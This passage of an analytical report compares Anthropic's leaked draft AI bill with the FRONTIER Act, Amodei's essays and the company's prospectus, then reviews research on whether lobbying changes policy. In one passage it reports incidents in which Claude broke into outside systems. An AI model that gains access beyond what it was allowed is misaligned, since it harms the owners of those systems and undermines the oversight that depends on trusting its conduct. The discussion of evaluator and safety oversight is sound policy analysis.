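| When must companies report serious incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Can the regulator set safety standards? | No | Yes, for companies' safety frameworks and for evaluators |
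| Which state laws does it override? | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, plus any power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

TechSpot put the harm thresholds in its headline, but the two bills share them, and Anthropic took them from California law. Huxiu pointed out that no publicly disclosed AI accident had reached them. That is true of the damage done so far, but both bills apply to damage that a model threatens to cause, so officials could in principle act after a near miss.

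The rules for evaluators differ much more. An applicant for a FRONTIER Act licence would have to show independence from the AI industry and explain its testing methods. A lenient evaluator would risk losing its licence. The regulator would have to revoke it if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

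Anthropic's draft had no such licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The ban on tying payment to results would not prevent this, because a company could hire a more agreeable evaluator the next year.

The FRONTIER Act has weaknesses too. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. The regulator could raise these thresholds as the industry changed but could not lower them. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's June framework had lower thresholds, covering developers of large models with AI revenue above $500 million a year or research spending above $1 billion.

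Hashim thought Anthropic's bill was much weaker overall, but preferred its provisions on company security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research. Mowshowitz also found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

### Whether a court should decide first

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to win in court first. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

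Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had fought OpenAI's subpoena the year before, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that its list of factors for the judge to consider did not include how the public might suffer if the model stayed in use. A judge would hear about that danger anyway, since it would be the reason for the case, but the company's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it off the list on purpose.

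Anthropic had good reason to distrust officials with this power. The Commerce Department had restricted two of its models in June, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused the military's terms. Review after the fact might not have reassured Anthropic either, because the FRONTIER Act sends appeals to the Washington court that had upheld the Pentagon's label three weeks before the leak.

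Hashim also thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government. He quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. This criticism is fair, because Congress could guard against abuse without making every emergency wait for a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, orders expire and the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing.

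The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and fines, so states would mainly have lost a power they might want later. Hashim thought that loss was serious because stronger state laws were on the way.

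The draft gave the Commerce Department no authority to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the federal rules if they proved too weak. Hashim called this indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the next year. At that pace, fixed rules could be out of date before Congress amended them.

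### How the draft compared with Amodei's essays

In his June essay, Amodei compared AI regulation to aircraft regulation and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's draft bill let the government block a release, but by a slower route than the comparison suggests. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, they issued an emergency order without needing a judge's permission. On this point, the FRONTIER Act is closer to Amodei's essay than Anthropic's draft was.

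In June, Amodei had also listed four dangers that could justify blocking a model. The draft bill allowed blocking for three of them but not for automated research, which it dealt with elsewhere. By September, he considered automated research one of the two main reasons to slow the whole industry down.

The draft was even further from the September essay. It required outside evaluators but no limit on the pace of AI progress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that some of the essay's ideas were so new that the company was still working out how to turn them into law. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted Congress to pass.

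This is a reasonable explanation for what the September draft left out, since a good law on a new subject takes more than a month to write. It doesn't explain the limits the draft put on the government and the states. Passing the draft as written would have made it harder for states to add the stricter measures Amodei was publicly asking for.

### Anthropic's replies

Cimino answered the critics the weekend after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Cimino's statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and disagreed with most of it.

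Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only with a "very strong federal standard". He admitted that the draft's language was not precise enough and promised a revision that would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress would not pass an AI law without it. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

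Cimino defended the court procedure by comparing it to how officials handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but agreed that the legal standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz thought the comparison failed because a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under workplace safety law, a judge can order a temporary halt without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

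Cimino was more flexible about the harm thresholds and said it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz agreed that they were too high but did not blame Anthropic alone, because the thresholds had always been a compromise with industry. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had shifted the balance of power, so people worried about AI no longer had to accept that compromise.

Calvin then published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that he thought were hard to reconcile with its warnings. The list included the company's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research, the draft bill, and a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In the letter, Anthropic said the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later withdrew that explanation,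 so it had to correct both the bill and the letter.

In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business and accepted that the letter and the draft bill "could have been handled better", according to Mowshowitz's summary. He countered with a list of costly decisions, including the filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

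Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. But it doesn't rebut Calvin's complaint about the bill, because a company can pay for its own precautions and still ask for laws that leave it too much freedom.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that Amodei went further on 7 December, calling the preemption language too broad and saying he had not read the text. He also said his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document. He insisted that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and said he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

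If this secondhand report is accurate, Amodei's explanation makes deliberate deception less likely, but his essays could still mislead readers, who might reasonably assume that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress for the same things. His account also fits poorly with the company's earlier ones. In October, a spokesperson recommended the draft's policies to Congress, and Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework that policymakers had requested.

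### The position on state laws in Part 2

Amodei had in effect replaced much of the draft by the time he published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. According to Parekh, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas. He also offered his principles as a guide for states and other countries, so his plan no longer depended on Congress acting first.

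Part 2 also reversed the draft's positions on evaluators and blocking. Government agencies or organisations they licensed would do the testing. The government could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent, using a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Parekh called the result close to a licence to train.

In those respects, Part 2 proposes more than the FRONTIER Act does. The change followed weeks of criticism and an election that gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress and made a stricter law more plausible. Either could have influenced Amodei, as could his growing alarm about automated research. A revised draft bill would be better evidence of Anthropic's position than another essay, because a bill has to specify details that an essay can leave open.

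### How liability changes what a company writes

The leaked bill embarrassed Anthropic, but the company faced no penalty for asking Congress for a weak law. By contrast, the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, includes an important false statement or omits something needed to keep it from being misleading. They usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they made a reasonable investigation.

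Buyers can claim for the fall in a share's value, up to its offer price, and Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The risk of lawsuits makes factual statements in a prospectus more reliable than those in an essay, but it makes warnings less informative. A company may be sued for leaving out a danger if it happens, but rarely gets into trouble for listing too many, so lawyers include almost anything that might go wrong. A warning in a prospectus shows that the company's lawyers thought a risk was worth disclosing, not that its leaders expect it to happen.

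Liability can also lead a company to promise less, because it can be fined for breaking a framework it has published. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that the new document had no binding rules on how the company used models internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei's essays now carry legal risk too. Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors and regulators can sue over misleading statements its executives make outside the prospectus, although they generally have to prove more than buyers suing over the prospectus itself. In 2018, Elon Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle a US regulator's case over Musk's tweets about taking the company private. Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was postponing its next model's training could have moved the company's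 share price, so he had a legal reason to describe the delay accurately.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus has passages on existential risk, slowing development and backlash against the company's public positions. Amodei's essays cover the same subjects, but they use the possibility of a catastrophe to argue for laws, while the prospectus discloses it as a reason the shares might lose value.

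The disclosures make it harder to argue that Anthropic frightens the public while reassuring its investors. But the company also told investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion. The claims are compatible because a technology can be both profitable and dangerous, but they give readers different reasons to care about how fast the company moves.

The interests of the public and shareholders are most likely to conflict over slowing development. Because the prospectus had raised the subject, investors will find it harder to complain that the delay announced on 30 November surprised them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider its public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. This gives them some legal room to slow development but does not require them to.

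In his January essay, Amodei pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that criticising government policy had not hurt the company. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that political backlash to such positions could hurt it. Both can be true, because past growth does not protect a company from the next dispute, but the essay presented mostly the encouraging side.

### The August risk report and the research threshold

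Anthropic's statements are hardest to reconcile on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a review published in November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report, which assesses the dangers of its models, understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also questioned the risk report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. The finding therefore does not mean that Anthropic had hidden an immediate danger.

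The finding still matters because outsiders rely on these reports to learn about models they cannot examine, and Anthropic chooses what the reports include. A report finished in August might have missed some of the acceleration Amodei described in September, so the gap does not prove that anyone deliberately played it down. But anyone who relied on the August report would have been less prepared for his call to slow down a few weeks later.

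Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November, five days after METR published its own estimate of the acceleration, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and "our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

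The order of events doesn't show that METR's work prompted the amendment. Anthropic had a separate reason to update the filing, because a registration statement has to be accurate when it takes effect. The wording is also legally cautious, since courts generally give companies more leeway for sincere opinions about the future than for statements of fact.

The amendment is consistent with the September essay if the policy's threshold is higher than the speed-up Amodei had already seen. But readers of the essay learned that AI was already transforming Anthropic's research, while investors learned that the company had crossed its threshold mainly because of what it expected next. METR's estimate supports the essay's description more than the August report's.

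### The same claims in three documents

The table combines Amodei's September and November essays, which together give his position by the end of the year. A dash marks a policy request that investors would not normally look for in a prospectus.

| Claim | Essays | Draft bill | Prospectus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, with thresholds for harm | Yes, as a risk to investors | Agreement |
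| AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Yes, drastically since about the summer | Covers automated research, but not as grounds for blocking a model | Threshold met, based on expectations and the overall rate of progress | Different emphasis |
| AI development should slow down | Yes, by law and through voluntary steps | No limit on pace | Discusses slowing as a business risk | Silence in the bill |
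| Government should be able to stop a dangerous model | Yes, including during training and before danger is imminent | Only through a court, and only if danger is imminent | — | Conflict |
| Outside evaluators need independent oversight | Yes, through government licences or direct government testing | No, evaluators certify themselves | — | Conflict |
| States should be free to pass stricter laws | Yes, in most areas | Not on disclosure, evaluation, incident reports or suspending models | — | Conflict |

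## Studies of whether corporate advocacy changes the rules

A leaked bill shows what a company asked for, but not whether asking made any difference. Political scientists have studied the effects of lobbying for decades, mostly in other industries, and have found that money and publicity influence policy less than people tend to assume. They have also found that companies often do best on issues few voters notice.

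### Why influence is hard to measure

To show that an essay changed a law, a researcher would need to know what law would have passed without it, and nobody can observe that. Executives often ask for things that are likely to happen anyway. An executive who publishes an essay supporting a disclosure rule just before legislators adopt it will look influential, even if no legislator read the essay.

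Studies can also underestimate influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group can lose and still have had influence, because its lobbying may have prevented a worse result. A group that shaped the first draft of a bill may also have no reason to lobby later, so a researcher who studies only the final stages will think it did nothing.

Companies also rarely rely on essays alone. Dür lists four ways to influence policy: contacting policymakers directly, persuading the public, helping to choose who holds office, and benefiting from officials' worries about where companies will invest. AI companies and their leaders have tried all four. They have met legislators in private, published essays and paid for election campaigns, and Sam Altman's 2023 remark about leaving the EU appealed to worries about investment. When a law then changes, it is hard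 to tell which of these efforts mattered.

### Tracing, scoring and comparing texts

In process tracing, researchers use documents and interviews to reconstruct a decision step by step, looking for each link between what a group did and what the law contains. The method suits a single well-documented case, such as Washington's facial recognition law. But private meetings leave gaps in the record, and a strict researcher may take a gap as evidence that the group had no influence. Interviews don't reliably fill the gaps, since lobbyists tend to claim credit and legislators tend to deny being influenced. Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence.

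Researchers who measure preference attainment look only at what a group asked for and what it got. This method can capture the effects of secret lobbying, which should show up in the result. But it tends to overestimate influence, because it also counts cases where a group got what it wanted for unrelated reasons. Researchers also usually have to rely on a group's stated position, and a company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants.

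A third method is to compare texts. Researchers look for wording that a company's document shares with a bill, or use a computer program to rate each document's position. Both approaches are practical for thousands of documents. But as with Microsoft's essays and the Washington bill, shared wording doesn't show how the words got from one text to the other.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found another problem with computer ratings. They studied 348 submissions to the European Commission's 2020–21 consultation on AI rules, whose senders had also answered survey questions. A language model rated how much concern about AI safety each submission expressed. Its ratings were almost identical across five runs but had practically no correlation (0.03) with the concern the senders reported in the survey. Ratings of two related concerns matched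 the survey only slightly better.

Business associations sounded more worried about AI's risks in their public texts than in the survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat this as proof of strategy, since people write differently for different audiences. But a researcher who inferred businesses' preferences only from the public texts could get them wrong, and that mistake would affect every later calculation of influence.

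### How a score of 60% shrinks

A preference attainment score can exaggerate a firm's influence. Suppose a firm asks for five changes to a bill and gets three, for a score of 60%.

The bill's sponsor had already drafted one of the three changes before the firm's letter arrived. Excluding it leaves two changes out of five, or 40%. Other groups had also asked for both of those changes. If the firm shares the credit for each equally with one other group, its score falls to 20%. If the other groups would have won both changes without the firm, its score falls to zero.

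Sharing credit equally is arbitrary. A more careful researcher would estimate how likely each change was without the firm, and credit the firm only with the remaining probability.

| Change | What else was behind it | Chance it would have happened anyway | Credit to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A trade association also asked for it | 50% | 0.5 |
| B | Several civil liberties groups also asked for it | 80% | 0.2 |
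| C | The sponsor had already drafted it | 100% | 0 |
| D and E | Legislators refused both | — | 0 |

The firm gets credit for 0.7 of a change out of five, or 14%. In general, if *n* is the number of requests and *q* is the chance that a granted change would have happened anyway, the firm's score is the sum of (1 − *q*) over the granted changes, divided by *n*. Nobody can look up *q*, but dated drafts and interviews with the sponsor can narrow the estimate, which is a good reason to combine this method with process tracing.

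Even a perfect estimate of *q* would leave a puzzle if either the firm or the trade association could have won change A without the other. Removing either letter would then change nothing, although the two together may have been the whole reason for the change.

The score can also be too low. If the firm persuaded the sponsor by telephone to leave out a much tougher clause, the letter would not show it. Dür also notes that a group may win on only 20% of the issues and still win on all the ones it cared about.

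The same doubts apply to the count of Anthropic's 15 requests on SB 1047.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen US federal issues, from trade with China to hearing tests for babies, for about four years each. Choosing at random avoided a common problem in writing about lobbying, which usually covers famous cases that may be famous because the lobbying worked. The researchers drew organisations from US lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

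After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. When it did change, the change was usually large. Wanting to keep the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

Money predicted very little about which side won. The researchers compared the opposing sides on each issue and checked how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
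|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Business wealth | 37 | 48% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 31 | 45% |

None of these results was statistically significant. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference in success.

Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless. Rich groups often ally with poor ones, and a strong campaign on one side tends to provoke a strong campaign on the other, as happened with Leading the Future and Public First in 2026. Existing policy may also reflect lobbying fights that rich groups won years earlier. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that the total money on each side can cancel out while the positions of a few long-established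 groups still affect policy, as the political scientist Martin Gilens found.

The advantage of existing policy helps explain why Congress adopted neither Altman's licensing agency nor the moratorium on state AI laws. AI companies had asked for both, though the two would have moved policy in nearly opposite directions. A lobbyist who opposed both would have had a perfect preference attainment score even without lobbying.

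The book also offers little hope of winning an argument by redefining it, since the terms of debate changed even partly on just 4 of the 98 issues. They changed completely only on a telephone tax, because a weakening economy made Congress want the revenue. About 81% of the groups' sides contacted ordinary members of Congress or their staff, but only 35% issued press releases or held press conferences.

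Executive essays on AI may have had a better chance of influencing how legislators saw the issue than these figures suggest. Baumgartner and colleagues studied attempts to change how people already saw an issue, and their method could not capture how people first came to see it. In 2023 most legislators were new to powerful AI, so early essays had fewer established views to change. By 2026 each side had well-funded opponents ready to respond.

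### What studies of AI lobbying have measured

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
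| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy aimed at policymakers | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Executive essays fit best under agenda-setting, the channel the experts mentioned most often. But these counts record opinions and don't measure influence. The experts may have repeated what they had read, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. The researchers also interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Such people might well have disagreed, since Dür found that campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other side's power.

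Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that shut out competitors, whereas David Sacks and Marc Andreessen have mostly warned about strict rules. Deciding what counts as capture is difficult because the interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reaches a much harsher conclusion. The researchers listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four important events. They found 249 instances, often alongside claims that regulation stifles innovation. The count shows which tactics journalists report, but not how common those tactics are, because reporters rarely write about companies' failed requests.

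*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the written comments companies send to US agencies, which often invite them before making a rule or a plan. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House was one such comment. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed very short comments and mass mailings, and used language models to find and classify the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

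The study found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society supplied more research and legal sources. It found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material nobody else can match, which is a common fear. The study did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, so it doesn't show that the companies lacked influence. A company with good access to officials may also have less need to cite research in public.

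Tran and colleagues review other studies of whether comments change rules, some of which found that businesses have more influence than other commenters. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect the rule in court. A company can truthfully tell its shareholders that a regulator discussed its views at length, even if the regulator rejected them.

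Companies can also influence rules after a law passes. In a study published in August 2026, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón compared the EU's AI Act with its code of practice and earlier ethics guidelines. They argued that large technology companies had taken on a growing role in carrying out the rules that govern them, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. Researchers who compare a company's requests only with the text of the Act would miss this influence.

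Companies sometimes offer promises instead of accepting rules, and a company that prefers promises to laws gets nearly everything it wants if nobody checks them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting their models' weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they kept secret, but the government had created no way to check.

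None of these studies isolated the effect of an executive essay.

### ExxonMobil's paid essays

The closest comparison from another industry is a 2017 study by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of how ExxonMobil communicated about climate change. For decades Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought space in the *New York Times* for advertisements written like opinion columns. Supran and Oreskes compared the advertisements with the company's scientific papers and internal documents, 187 texts in all. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt.

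ExxonMobil objected that the study blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged in 1999. In a 2020 analysis of additional documents, Supran and Oreskes found that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research while its advertisements cast doubt on that science, and that the merged company's advertisements continued to do so.

This is good evidence that the company misled the public, but it doesn't show how the advertisements affected policy. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Many senators had their own reasons to protect jobs at home, so the advertisements may have made little difference to such a lopsided vote.

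ExxonMobil publicly played down a danger that its scientists took seriously, whereas critics usually accuse AI executives of exaggerating danger. The business associations in the EU consultation did sound more worried in public than in the survey. But outsiders could test ExxonMobil's sincerity only because they had decades of internal documents. They have no comparable collection for an AI company, though lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI may produce one.

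### When attention weakens the author

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business wins most easily when the public isn't paying attention. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect many workers, but few voters take an interest in them. Legislators therefore deferred to managers, who knew the subject and had skilled lobbyists. Culpepper contrasted takeovers with executive pay, which angers voters and gets politicians' attention.

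Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* quotes the claim that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue. Mark Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce fits this claim. Across more than two thousand issues, the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it, according to the journal American Affairs.

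An executive who publishes an essay about AI is trying to draw more public attention to the subject. If the essay succeeds, more voters, reporters and rival groups will take an interest in the law, and the executive will have less control over what it contains. Anthropic's draft bill fits this pattern. After it leaked, critics used Amodei's own warnings to demand a stricter one.

If Culpepper is right, a company that only wanted to write its own rules would do better to avoid publicity and work through its lawyers. A loud public warning is therefore slightly better evidence of sincerity than it would otherwise be. It is only slightly better because executives may not expect publicity to make them lose control of the rules, and some may want attention for other reasons, such as selling their products.

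Business can win even when politics is noisy. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) wrote that companies had learned to fight more public battles. Swiss business groups lost referendums on immigration and executive pay, but helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small family firms. He also thought that individual companies now mattered more than business associations, which lets governments play companies off against each other. AI companies have made this easier by disagreeing in public over SB 1047 and the moratorium on state laws.

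SB 1047 is a partial counterexample to Culpepper's theory. It was one of the most publicised AI bills of 2024, and Governor Newsom still vetoed it, as the companies opposing it wanted. But most of that publicity probably reached people who already followed technology. The search data from Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that few other voters were thinking about AI regulation then, so few were likely to punish Newsom whether he signed the bill or vetoed it. Many executive essays may have had too few readers to test the theory at all.

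Companies can also influence which issues people pay attention to. Morgan and Ibsen describe salience as something people create rather than a fixed property of a policy area. In *Beyond formal politics*, Clara Heinrich treats firms' power to shape which issues and remedies people consider as a distinct form of business power. An essay can draw national attention to extinction or job losses while the question of who will license the evaluators gets almost none.

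This suggests that comparing clauses within a single AI law would be a better test than comparing famous bills with obscure ones. Researchers could measure how often companies got their way on clauses that newspapers covered before the vote and how often they did on clauses that received no coverage.
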